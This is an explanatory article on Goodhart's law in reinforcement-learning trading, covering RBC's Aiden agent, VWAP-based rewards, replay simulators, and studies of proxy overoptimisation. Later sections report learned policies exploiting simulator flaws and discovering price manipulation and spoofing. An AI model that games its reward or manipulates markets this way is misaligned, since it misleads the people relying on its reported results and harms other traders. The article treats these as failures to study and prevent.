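# Goodhart and regression risks in trading policies trained for reward

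## Trading policies, rewards and Goodhart's law

A trading policy is a rule that maps what a computer program observes in a market to the orders it places. Programmers can write the rule by hand, or the program can learn it through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. In training, the program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The learned rule is usually a neural network. Moody and Saffell applied reinforcement learning to trading in 2001, without a separate forecast of prices. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) reviews 167 articles from 2017 to 2025 on the uses of reinforcement learning in finance.

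The reward is a stand-in for what the trader wants. A broker wants to buy shares cheaply for its clients in future markets, but training can only use something like a price difference computed on recorded or simulated data. Training strongly optimises the policy to raise that number, so the policy may score well in training and trade poorly afterwards. Much of the literature on such failures goes back to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise it as a target.

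### One buy order

The New York, Nasdaq and Toronto exchanges are limit order markets. A limit order states a side (buy or sell), a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Unmatched orders wait in the limit order book. The highest buy price in the book is the bid, and the lowest sell price is the ask. The spread is the difference between them, and the mid-price is their average. A market order has no price limit and trades at the best prices available.

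RBC Borealis, the artificial-intelligence research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), explains the mechanics with an order book in which sellers offer 500 shares at $166.00 and 250 at $166.01. Suppose that sellers also offer 1,000 shares at $166.02 and that the highest bid is $165.98, so the mid-price is $165.99. If a broker buys 1,000 shares for a client with one market order, it gets 500 at $166.00, 250 at $166.01 and 250 at $166.02, an average of $166.0075. The lowest ask is now $166.02, and the mid-price has risen to $166.00. That rise is market impact, the price movement that a trader's own orders cause. Slippage is the difference between the price the broker obtained and a benchmark price. Measured against the initial mid-price, it is 1.75 cents a share.

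A limit order caps the price but doesn't guarantee the quantity. In an example from RBC Borealis, a trader orders 1,750 shares at 166.01 or better and gets 750. The other 1,000 join the buy side of the order book as the new highest bid, where everyone can see them.

The broker could also split the client's 1,000 shares, the parent order, into smaller child orders. If it buys 250 shares every quarter of an hour, at market prices of 166.00, 166.01, 166.03 and 166.04, it pays 166.02 on average. That equals the hour's time-weighted average price, or TWAP, which is why traders also call this schedule of equal slices TWAP. The volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, weights each price by the number of shares traded at it. If the whole market traded 5,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 2,000 shares in the four quarters, VWAP is 166.013. The same four purchases then have no slippage against TWAP, 0.7 cents a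 share against VWAP and 3 cents a share against the starting mid-price.

Here splitting cost the client more than the single market order did, because the price rose while the broker waited. If the price had fallen by the same steps, the average would have been 165.98 and splitting would have been much cheaper. An execution strategy must weigh market impact against this timing risk. Little money is at stake for 1,000 shares, but an institution's order may use up the visible supply at many price levels. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) explains that part of such an order's impact is delayed, because other traders' orders react after the immediate price shift.

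### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning describes a problem like this one as a loop. At each time step the agent, meaning the program that makes the decisions, observes a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The environment moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ and returns a reward. The policy, written $\pi$, gives an action for each state, or more often a probability for every possible action. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the quantity that training maximises as

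$$E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $T$ the last time step and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29 today. The discounting makes the agent care about later consequences without giving them equal weight. It can still be hard to tell which of many earlier actions earned a late reward, a difficulty that researchers call temporal credit assignment.

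Halperin and colleagues apply the definitions to a trader who must sell 100,000 shares within an hour. The state consists of the shares still to sell, the minutes left, the price, the spread, the depth of the book and recent volatility. The action is the number of shares to sell now. The reward is the price received minus two weighted penalties, one for market impact and one for the risk of the unsold inventory. Somebody has to choose the two weights, and the optimal policy can change with that choice.

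The $E_\pi$ in the formula is an average, and the standard objective ignores the spread around it. Suppose one policy earns 1 every day, and another earns 2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 90 on the remaining day. Their averages are 1 and 1.08, so training selects the second policy despite its occasional large loss. Halperin and colleagues call this version of the method risk-neutral and consider it often inadequate for finance, especially where the reward is plain profit.

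The textbook formulation also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but a trader cannot see hidden orders or other participants' intentions and must infer them from the visible order book. The agent's actions also don't always have much effect on the state. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (Felizardo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) separates full reinforcement learning problems, where an action affects both the reward and the next state, from contextual bandits, where it affects only the immediate reward. A small investor's purchase barely moves a share price, whereas a broker with a large parent order changes the order book from which the policy reads its next state.

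### Execution, market making and portfolio trading

An execution policy is given a quantity to trade and a deadline, and it chooses only when and how aggressively to place the child orders. The reward is usually based on slippage or on implementation shortfall, the cost relative to the price when the decision to trade was made. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, the earliest application of reinforcement learning to execution used historical trade data and a table with an estimated value for each state-action pair.

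A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time. In the book above, one who buys at 165.98 and sells at 166.00 earns the 2-cent spread. The risk is that sellers keep arriving and buyers do not, leaving the market maker with a growing inventory of shares whose price may fall. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a fixed maximum number of lots that the agent may allocate to orders at each decision. The reward at each step is the cash flow from the orders that fill. A final reward depends on the state at the end, so the developer can use it to account for the value of leftover inventory.

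Profit alone is an ambiguous reward for a market maker. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*, note that market makers earn money both from the spread and from price changes in what they hold, so a policy that gambles on its inventory can look like a good market maker while prices move in its favor. They describe a remedy by Spooner and colleagues (2018), who dampened the reward asymmetrically so that the agent gained more by supplying liquidity than by holding a large position.

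Directional and portfolio policies decide what to own. For a single asset, Felizardo and colleagues describe actions coded as −1 (a bet on a fall), 0 (no position) and 1 (a bet on a rise), or as any number in between. For a portfolio, the action is a list of weights, one per asset. The reward may be profit, return, or a risk-adjusted figure such as the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean excess return by its standard deviation. These policies generally get the noisiest feedback of the policy types discussed here, because a portfolio's profit depends heavily on where the market went. An execution policy avoids much of that noise because each parent order is compared with a benchmark that moves with the market.

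### Aiden

Aiden is an execution agent that RBC Capital Markets and RBC Borealis developed for production use. A client specifies a quantity and a time window, and Aiden works the order.

Aiden's state consists of several hundred numbers. The market features come from formulas that the developers wrote by hand to measure quantities such as liquidity, recent price changes and the imbalance between buy and sell volumes. Other features, which RBC Borealis calls self-aware, record Aiden's own situation, such as how aggressive it has recently been and how many shares remain. The developers rescale the inputs to remove absolute prices and volumes, since the same policy has to handle very different stocks.

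At each step, Aiden picks a level of aggressiveness, and separate software turns that level into limit orders. The levels range from doing nothing or withdrawing orders already in the book to crossing the spread, which for a buyer means paying the ask and trading immediately. Because the policy can only choose among a few levels, training can discover fewer strange ways to earn reward than if the policy set every price and quantity itself.

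RBC bases the reward on the difference between the market's VWAP over the period and the prices Aiden achieved. In the example above, buying at 166.02 against a VWAP of 166.013 would count as a shortfall of 0.7 cents a share. Nobody knows the VWAP until the period ends, so the feedback comes late.

RBC trains Aiden with policy-gradient algorithms. The program trades with the current policy, then adjusts the network to make actions followed by high rewards more probable. Training on raw rewards is unstable, so the network has an actor output that gives the action probabilities and a critic output that predicts the total future reward from the current state. An action becomes more probable when the reward exceeds the critic's prediction. A recurrent connection carries information from one step to the next, because a single snapshot of the order book shows only part of the market's condition.

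RBC adds a safeguard called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares an action's probability under the new parameters with its probability under the old ones. With a tolerance of 0.2, for example, PPO gives no further credit for making a successful action more likely once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. This is called clipping, and it limits the size of a change to the policy without altering the rewards.

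All this takes far more experience than an agent could get from live trading in a reasonable time, and an untrained agent in a real market would lose real money. RBC's developers therefore train Aiden in a simulated market based on historical trading data, where it can learn much faster than real time. They can also have several learning agents compete in the same simulation. Aiden therefore learns, at least at first, to exploit the behaviour of the simulation.

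### Goodhart's remark and its four forms

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he made the remark now known as Goodhart's law, in a half-joking footnote to a 1975 conference paper in Australia. Around 1970 the Bank's economists had estimated an apparently stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that finding as one argument for lifting its controls on bank lending, but the relation for broad money broke down within a couple of years. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The shorter version about measures and targets is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

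Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a proxy $M$, and so keeps only the states of the world where $M$ exceeds some threshold. In a trading firm, the developer is the regulator, the training reward is $M$, and searching for higher reward has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

In the regressional form the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Whoever selects for a high $M$ selects for a high $G$ and for favourable noise together, so the goal predictably falls short of the proxy. If goal and noise are both normally distributed around zero, the expected goal is

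$$E[G \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma^2}\,M$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of the goal and $\sigma^2$ that of the noise. With equal variances, half of any high score is luck on average. A trading example: the policy that comes top among fifty in a backtest, a test on past data, probably owes part of its lead to price moves that happened to suit it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the amount of noise can discount the score accordingly.

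The strength of the Goodhart effect depends heavily on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, goal plus discrepancy, and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normal. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the effect is strong, and among the highest proxy values, higher scores go with worse outcomes. Bai and colleagues note that financial data often have heavy tails. This does not show that the gap between reward and goal has them too, but normal noise is a convenient assumption for a developer to make.

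Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which its link to the goal was observed. A simplified model may fit well in ordinary conditions because the terms it leaves out are small there, but those terms may dominate at the extremes. For instance, if a simulator estimates trading costs from orders of a few hundred shares, a policy trained in it may settle on orders of fifty thousand, where the estimate is badly wrong. Discounting for noise does not help, because the error is systematic and the data do not show how large it is.

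The causal form arises when acting on the system changes the relation between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a wind-speed model to choose sites for windmills. Building enough windmills slows the wind, which makes the model inaccurate even if it was correct before. In trading, an execution policy that accounts for most of a day's volume pulls the VWAP towards its own price, so its slippage against the VWAP shrinks while the client pays no less.

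Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Traders who work out that a policy buys whenever buy orders outnumber sell orders can post buy orders they intend to cancel and then sell to the policy at the higher price. A replay of old market data contains no such opponents, because nobody trading at the time knew that the policy would exist.

These mechanisms often operate together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the earlier post in which Garrabrant introduced the four forms, objects that the regressional form does not feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection has some force. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, which is what happened to Goodhart's money-demand relation. With normal noise,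 however, a higher score still indicates a better policy, though by less than the score suggests. Considering all four forms is still useful in trading because they need different fixes. A developer can correct for selection luck with statistics, but the other forms require changes to the reward, the simulator or the way the policy trades.

### Two kinds of regression, and regimes

Regressional Goodhart is named after regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose a developer picks the best of many execution policies, and its backtest beats VWAP by 0.8 cents a share, of which 0.3 is skill and 0.5 is luck. On fresh data, the policy should beat VWAP by about 0.3 cents. The result drops even though neither the policy nor the market has changed, because 0.8 was an overestimate from the start.

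A performance regression is a drop in a policy's quality after the market changes or someone updates the policy. Software engineers use "regression" this way when a new version breaks something that used to work. For example, a policy has regressed if it beat VWAP by 0.3 cents for six months and then fell behind it by 0.2 cents after retraining.

Selection luck and a change in the market or the policy can look identical on a chart of live results, since both leave results below what the developer expected. To tell them apart, the developer needs an out-of-sample figure, measured on data not used to train or choose the policy. Selection luck would make that figure lower than the backtest, but so would a faulty simulator. A lasting drop below an established out-of-sample level suggests that the market or the policy has changed. If a policy goes live in the same week that volatility doubles,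 both problems may affect it at once, and its first month of results will not separate them.

Such market changes are usually described as shifts between regimes, which are periods when volatility, liquidity and price behaviour follow a roughly stable pattern. In the calm book above, a market order for 1,000 shares paid an average of 0.75 cents a share more than the best ask. Under stress, sellers might offer only 50 shares at each one-cent step, so the same order would go through twenty price levels and pay an average of 9.5 cents a share more than the best ask. Hoque and colleagues attribute regime shifts to new regulation, new technology and changes in how participants behave. Halperin and colleagues expect that agents can learn to recognise regimes and adjust to them, which assumes that the training data contain those regimes.

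Manheim and Garrabrant also use the phrase "change in regime", but for a kind of extremal Goodhart rather than a change in the market. In their sense, the proxy relates differently to the goal once its value passes a certain boundary, and optimisation pushes the policy across that boundary. A market regime can end without any change in the policy's behaviour.

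## Gaps between the reward, the simulator and the trader's goal

A policy can serve the trader badly even if luck played no part in its high training score. The reward may leave out something the trader cares about, or the simulator may respond to orders in a way that no exchange would.

### What common rewards leave out

The simplest reward for a policy that decides what to own is profit per step, the change in the value of its cash and holdings. The mid-price is the obvious choice for valuing the holdings. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 shares in the order book described earlier and buys 1,000 more with a market order. The mid-price rises from 165.99 to 166.00, so the old shares gain $100 on paper. The new shares cost 166.0075 on average and lose $7.50. The agent receives a reward of $92.50 for pushing up the price of its own holdings, although the best bid is still 165.98.

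*Myopic Optimality* (Ma, 2025), a preprint that argues against reinforcement learning in portfolio management, values holdings at the mid-price minus half the spread and a further discount for selling a large block. If the developer deducts only the half-spread, the same purchase brings a reward of −$27.50. Ma notes that bank capital rules accept the mid-price only where the bank has evidence that it could close the position at that price; accounting standards are more lenient.

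The Sharpe ratio brings risk into the reward, but only the risk that appears in the data. The policy described earlier earns 2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 90 on the remaining day. Its true annualised Sharpe ratio is about 1.9, which many investors would find attractive. Sixty days of training data have a 55 per cent chance of missing the loss, and the ratio is then infinite because the profits never vary. Training on this reward can therefore favour policies that collect small, steady gains but risk a rare large loss, as a seller of insurance does. The ratio also counts an unusually good day as risk, and it does not account for scale. If the simulator charges the same cost per share at every size, trading 100 shares and 100,000 shares earns the same score.

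An execution policy can use implementation shortfall as its reward, measured from the arrival price, which is the mid-price when the order came in. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, the earliest reinforcement learning study of execution minimised this quantity. Shortfall is close to what the client loses, but it is very noisy. If a $166 share moves by 2 per cent a day in random steps, and an order is spread evenly over one hour of a 6.5-hour trading day, the average price will typically differ from the arrival price by about 75 cents either way, even if the order has no impact on the price. A developer would need more than 5,600 such orders to bring the standard error of a policy's average cost down to one cent.

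A reward based on shortfall can also leave out the shares that the policy never bought. A policy that buys 200 of 1,000 shares cheaply and then stops scores very well on those 200. The full definition of shortfall includes the cost of the other 800 at the later price, but a reward computed only from completed trades omits it.

### Slippage against VWAP

Comparing the agent with the market's VWAP removes most of this noise. *Trade Platform with Reinforcement Learning* (Burhani, Mudassir and colleagues, 2019), a patent application by RBC, describes such a reward. The system divides the slippage by the average spread in each interval, then rewards the agent according to the change from one interval to the next, after normalising and clipping that change. Slippage alone would not give the agent a reason to finish the order, but one claim adds a punishment for falling outside set tolerances around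 the completion schedule.

The patent application defines the market's VWAP over the trades of all participants, which include the agent. Suppose that the agent is buying, that its trades are a fraction $f$ of market volume at an average price $A$, and that everyone else's trades average $O$. Then

$$\text{VWAP} = fA + (1-f)O$$

$$\text{slippage} = A - \text{VWAP} = (1-f)(A-O)$$

The result depends on how much more the agent paid than other traders, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the agent's share of the market grows. The arrival price does not appear in it. Two invented orders show the effect.

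| | Agent is 5% of volume | Agent is 50% of volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival price | 166.00 | 166.00 |
| Agent's average price, $A$ | 166.06 | 166.54 |
| Others' average price, $O$ | 166.02 | 166.50 |
| VWAP | 166.022 | 166.52 |
| Slippage against VWAP | 3.8 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Shortfall against arrival price | 6 cents | 54 cents |

In both cases the agent paid 4 cents more than everyone else. The reward is still higher in the 50 per cent case, even though the client pays 48 cents a share more, or $48,000 on an order for 100,000 shares. If the agent were the only trader in the market, slippage would be zero at any price. An agent with a fixed quantity to buy can raise $f$ by trading faster or in quieter minutes.

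Such shares of volume are realistic. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* (2021) reports that leading trading firms account for more than 10 per cent of total volume in some cases. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites broker data in which large orders account for 3 to 40 per cent of trading while they run. At 40 per cent, the comparison with VWAP understates the gap between the agent's price and everyone else's by two fifths.

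The developer could improve the benchmark by leaving out the agent's own trades. Slippage would then be 4 cents in both columns, but the extra 48 cents would still not show up because the other buyers paid the higher price too. TWAP has the same limitation. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (2023) measures cost against TWAP, in a task where the agent must sell 0.5 per cent of the previous day's volume within half an hour. TWAP doesn't weight prices by volume, so the factor $(1-f)$ disappears, but the prices in the average still contain the agent's impact. The price may instead have risen by 48 cents because of news unrelated to the agent. A benchmark from the same period cannot separate the two causes, so using one to reduce noise in the reward also removes some information about impact.

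### Why training on a proxy helps and then hurts

Training on VWAP slippage would probably improve execution at first, because an untrained policy makes many mistakes that are bad by any measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why further training on an imperfect proxy can undo part of the gain.

A policy's occupancy measure, written $\eta$, lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The expected total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, $\eta \cdot R$, and the achievable occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces in a space of many dimensions. Training moves a point through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch through the interior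 raises both. When the point reaches a face, it can only slide along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

A flat example has the same geometry. Let two numbers $x$ and $y$ describe a policy, with the untrained policy at (0, 0). The proxy is $y$, the true reward is $0.8x + 0.6y$, and the policy must satisfy $0.6x + 0.8y \le 0.8$. Training first raises $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 0, and the true reward rises to 0.6. The constraint then binds, so $y$ can rise further only if $x$ falls, and the proxy does not depend on $x$. If training continues to $x = -0.4$ and $y = 1.3$, the proxy rises by another 0.3 while the true reward falls to 0.46.

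Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. Let $R_1$ be the proxy, $J_{R_1}(\pi_i)$ the expected proxy reward of the policy after $i$ updates, and $\theta$ the largest angle that the developer believes possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M_\tau R_1 \rVert$$

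The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in the policy's behaviour. On the right, $M_\tau R_1$ is the part of the proxy that affects how policies compare in the given environment. In the flat example, the angle is about 53 degrees and its sine is 0.8. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance and passes the test. Moving along the constraint would gain only 0.6, so the rule stops training at the corner, where the true reward is highest on this path.

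The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, and that $\theta$ is a valid upper bound. If the developer sets $\theta$ too low, the policy may do as badly as one trained without a stopping rule. The stopping point is the best in the worst case only if the proxy gain per unit of distance also falls steadily during training. When it doesn't, the rule may stop at a poorer policy but still prevents the drop in true reward.

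Karwowski and colleagues ran their experiments in small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and built proxies at increasing distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. This percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often trading rewards fail. Their stopping rule removed the drop in every case, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

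Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained policies to score well on the smaller models, using PPO, the algorithm that RBC uses for Aiden. The policies' scores from the large model first rose and later fell. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot explain such a fall. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In their runs it had about the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

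A trading firm would have trouble measuring the angle $\theta$ because it cannot write down the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate the angle if it had an expensive but direct way to evaluate the true reward. In trading, that might mean randomly assigning live client orders to different policies and comparing their shortfall, with thousands of orders per policy because of the noise. The developer would also need the occupancy measure. Because Aiden's state has several hundred numbers, the developer could only approximate this measure from simulated runs, which Karwowski and colleagues describe as potentially expensive and noisy.

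A more basic limit is that the theorem compares two rewards in the same environment. If the simulator is wrong, even a perfect reward and a correct $\theta$ offer no protection. A cruder approach would be to save the policy at intervals, test each version on a quantity that the reward leaves out, such as shortfall on real orders, and keep the version that does best. This does not require $\theta$, but it has no guarantee, and picking the best of several noisy results reintroduces selection luck.

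### What a replay of recorded data cannot show

Many researchers train trading policies on a replay of historical orders. In *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022), the agent chooses how to distribute its orders over the price levels of the order book. The simulator then replays the historical orders up to the next time step, and the agent chooses again.

In the earlier example, the agent buys 1,000 shares with a market order. The simulator works up the recorded book and correctly charges an average of 166.0075 per share. In a real market, other sellers would now notice the demand, and some would cancel their orders or raise their prices. The replay instead continues with the recorded orders, which were placed when nobody had bought these 1,000 shares. Some simulators also reload the recorded book at each step, so the 500 shares at 166.00 reappear and the agent can buy them again.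 The agent then learns that ten orders of 1,000 shares, one step apart, cost no more per share than a single one.

*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) distinguishes direct impact (the shares an order removes from the book) from indirect impact (the reaction of other traders). It notes that many reinforcement learning studies model only direct impact or ignore impact altogether. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own replay environment, which does not model how other traders adjust their quotes when the agent reveals its interest in trading.

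The missing part can be large. Empirical studies of metaorders, a term for parent orders that traders execute in many pieces, have found an approximate square-root law:

$$I(Q) = \sigma\, Y \left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{0.5}$$

Here $I$ is the expected price change, $\sigma$ the daily volatility, $Q$ the size of the order, $V$ the day's volume and $Y$ a constant of about 0.5. For a share at $166 with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by about 16.6 cents. An order four times as large moves it twice as far. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested a plain replay and found that it did not reproduce this relationship for any of five stocks.

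Limit orders raise a different problem, because the simulator must estimate whether an order that was never in the market would have been filled. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) treats the agent's bid as filled when it is higher than the lowest recorded ask, and the agent's ask as filled when it is lower than the highest recorded bid. The simulator ignores the agent's market impact on the grounds that the agent's orders are small.

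A more detailed simulator tracks the agent's place in the queue, since orders at the same price trade in order of arrival. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses data on ten securities over eight months of 2010, which include only the total volume at each price. When a cancellation reduces that total, the data don't show whether the cancelled order was ahead of the agent or behind it. The paper's simulator treats cancellations as spread evenly through the queue, so with 600 shares ahead of the agent and 200 behind, a cancellation has a 75 per cent chance of coming from ahead. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Market-Making* (2024), most market-making models do not track queue position accurately.

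A policy that overestimates its place in the queue is credited with trades it would not really get, many of them profitable. A buy order at the back of the queue trades mostly after sellers have filled the orders ahead of it, often just before the price drops. An order near the front also trades when a small sell order arrives and the price doesn't move.

Replay has the advantage of using the spreads, volumes and bursts of activity of an actual market. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* considers it accurate as long as the agent's orders are too small to change much of what follows. That assumption is reasonable for a market maker that quotes a few hundred shares of a heavily traded stock, but less so when the policy chooses its own order size. Training may then push the policy towards orders too large for the assumption to hold, which is a case of extremal Goodhart.

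### Simulators that react

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) measures the effect of leaving this reaction out of a simulator. The paper fits a statistical model to two years of order data for four large US stocks. The model generates each new order at random, with probabilities that depend on the spread and on the imbalance between the best bid and the best ask. The paper then makes these probabilities depend on recent trades too, so that sell orders become more likely after a run of buying, an effect that fades over minutes. With this addition, a simulated buy metaorder pushes the price up at a slowing rate, and the price falls part of the way back afterwards.

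Noble and colleagues tested a strategy that trades on a predictive signal, with a cap on how many shares it may hold. Without market impact, its profit kept rising as they raised the cap. With impact, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain cap because the strategy's own trades used up the signal's advantage. They also tested a faster strategy that trades on order book imbalance. Excluding that strategy's own trades from the impact mechanism overstated its profit, and the error grew with position size. A developer who searched for the best cap without self-impact would pick the largest one available, where the profit figure is least reliable.

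The simulator still has gaps. Noble and colleagues had no records of real metaorders, so they tuned the strength of the reaction to a theoretical curve, which they present as illustrative. Large price moves are rarer in the simulator than in the data. The simulator also reproduces average conditions but not differences from day to day, so it would train a policy on only one regime.

Another approach fills the market with simulated traders. *Get Real* (2019) supports this approach, arguing that replay is not sufficient for backtesting or designing strategies, but adds that realistic configurations of such traders are hard to find. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains and tests an execution agent in ABIDES, a widely used simulator of this type, so the agent faces its own market impact. However, the test cannot show whether the simulated traders behave like real ones,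 because the same traders appear in training and testing. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also conducted entirely in ABIDES, recommends combining simulated and real experience or continuing to train in the live market, although learning there is slow and mistakes cost real money.

More recent simulators use neural networks trained to predict the next message in a stream of orders. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five of them on five Nasdaq stocks. They inserted metaorders of 100 small market orders, once buying and once selling each time, and measured how far the generated price moved. They also repeated each run with the inserted orders filled but left out of the network's input. In all 25 combinations of network and stock, the price moved at least three times as far when the input included the orders. The networks had therefore learned to react to trades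 without being trained to do so.

However, the reaction has the wrong shape. Nigmatulin and colleagues measured exponents from 0.63 to 1.21, compared with 0.5 in the square-root law. Doubling an order should multiply its impact by about 1.4, but at an exponent of 1.21 it multiplies the impact by 2.3. On AMD, the stock they report in most detail, the constant $Y$ was between 2.2 and 8.6, or 4 to 17 times the empirical value. Real prices fall back to about two thirds of their peak within one or two times the duration of the metaorder, and to about half by ten times the duration. None of the five networks showed a credible decline. On AMD, four of the five prices ended above their level when the buying stopped, and the fifth drifted so much by itself that its fall is weak evidence of a decline. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute the problem to short memory, since the networks train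 on a few hundred or a few thousand messages while a metaorder on AMD spans about 40,000.

A simulator that exaggerates market impact can remove an agent's reason to learn a habit that saves money in a real market. If impact never fades in the simulator, the agent gains nothing by pausing to let the order book refill, so it has no reason to learn to pause. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) argues that a simulator should be too hard rather than too easy, because strategies practically never do better in reality than in their backtests. That argument works for deciding whether to use a finished strategy, but it is less reassuring for training.

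Choosing the simulator whose output looks most like real data also does not reliably give accurate price impact. Nigmatulin and colleagues compared each model's standard realism score with its error on the impact exponent. The relation varied by stock, and on Microsoft the models with more realistic output tended to have larger errors.

### Policies that exploit a simulator or cost model

Researchers have measured cases of strategies that profit from flaws in a simulated market. The clearest case with a learning agent is in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026). The simulated market follows a simple equation in which each trade moves the price permanently, but large trades move it less per share than small ones. The agent must begin and end with no shares, so it can expect a profit only from its own effect on the price.

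A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a trade moves the price by one cent times the square root of its size, and ignore other costs. The agent buys four single shares at 100.00, 100.01, 100.02 and 100.03, which leaves the price at 100.04. It then sells all four at once at 100.04, and the price falls by 2 cents only after the sale. The agent has made 10 cents from its own price impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues include a temporary cost that grows with the size of each trade, and prove that round trips can still be profitable.

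Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the learning agent with a conventional method that knew the correct equation but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. At intermediate volatility, the agent found profitable round trips without knowing the equation and did better than the conventional method. At low volatility, the conventional method won because its estimates were accurate. At high volatility, neither found profitable round trips. Tsaknaki and colleagues present this as a warning about market manipulation and link it to badly specified rewards. It is equally a warning about impact models, because much of the impact fades in real markets, and an agent trained on an equation without that decay may learn round trips that lose money outside the simulator.

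*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* reports that simple, hand-designed market-making strategies earned large and consistent profits in a neural simulator called LOBGAN. Market making can be profitable in reality, but it should not be this easy. The researchers traced one weakness to how LOBGAN places orders relative to the current best price. A trader could shift that price with a single aggressive limit order, and the simulated traders would then place their orders around the new level. The experiments did not include a training algorithm, but one that tries millions of actions would presumably find such a weakness too.

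These results all come from simulations. They show that learning agents can find such flaws and that simple strategies can profit from them, but not how much a firm would lose by trading the resulting policy with real money. The flaw may also be as simple as leaving out transaction costs, which makes frequent trading free in the test. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested language-model trading agents in backtests, simulations or live markets, and only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

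### How other traders exploit a predictable policy

The simulated traders in these experiments did not target the agent specifically. Real traders look out for large orders, and they can learn to predict a policy that always reacts to the same situation in the same way. The schedule that buys 250 shares every 15 minutes is an extreme case. After a few rounds, another trader can buy shortly before the next purchase and sell to the schedule at a higher price. A learned policy is less regular, but much of its behaviour depends on the order book, so other traders can influence it by changing the book.

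Researchers have reproduced such behaviour in artificial markets. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe an experiment by Mizuta (2020) in which a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and varies the most successful strategies, found a pump-and-dump pattern that nobody had programmed into it. The manipulator buys until the price rises, trend followers buy because it is rising, and the manipulator sells to them. The pattern emerged because the trend followers reacted predictably. In an earlier experiment, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (2016) let the learning agent choose from ready-made honest and manipulative actions, and studied how transaction costs, penalties and liquidity affect whether manipulation is profitable.

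*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) studies spoofing, in which a trader posts orders they intend to cancel. Its simulated market includes traders who follow order book imbalance and so can be misled by spoofing. In one version, the learning agent could not cancel its orders but still learned to trade profitably. It lost money on only 5 per cent of the simulated days, by an average of $195, and a spoofing detector found almost no sign of spoofing. Removing an action can therefore, at little apparent cost, keep a firm's own policy from learning to manipulate the market. It does not protect a firm whose policy follows imbalance from rivals who can still cancel their orders.

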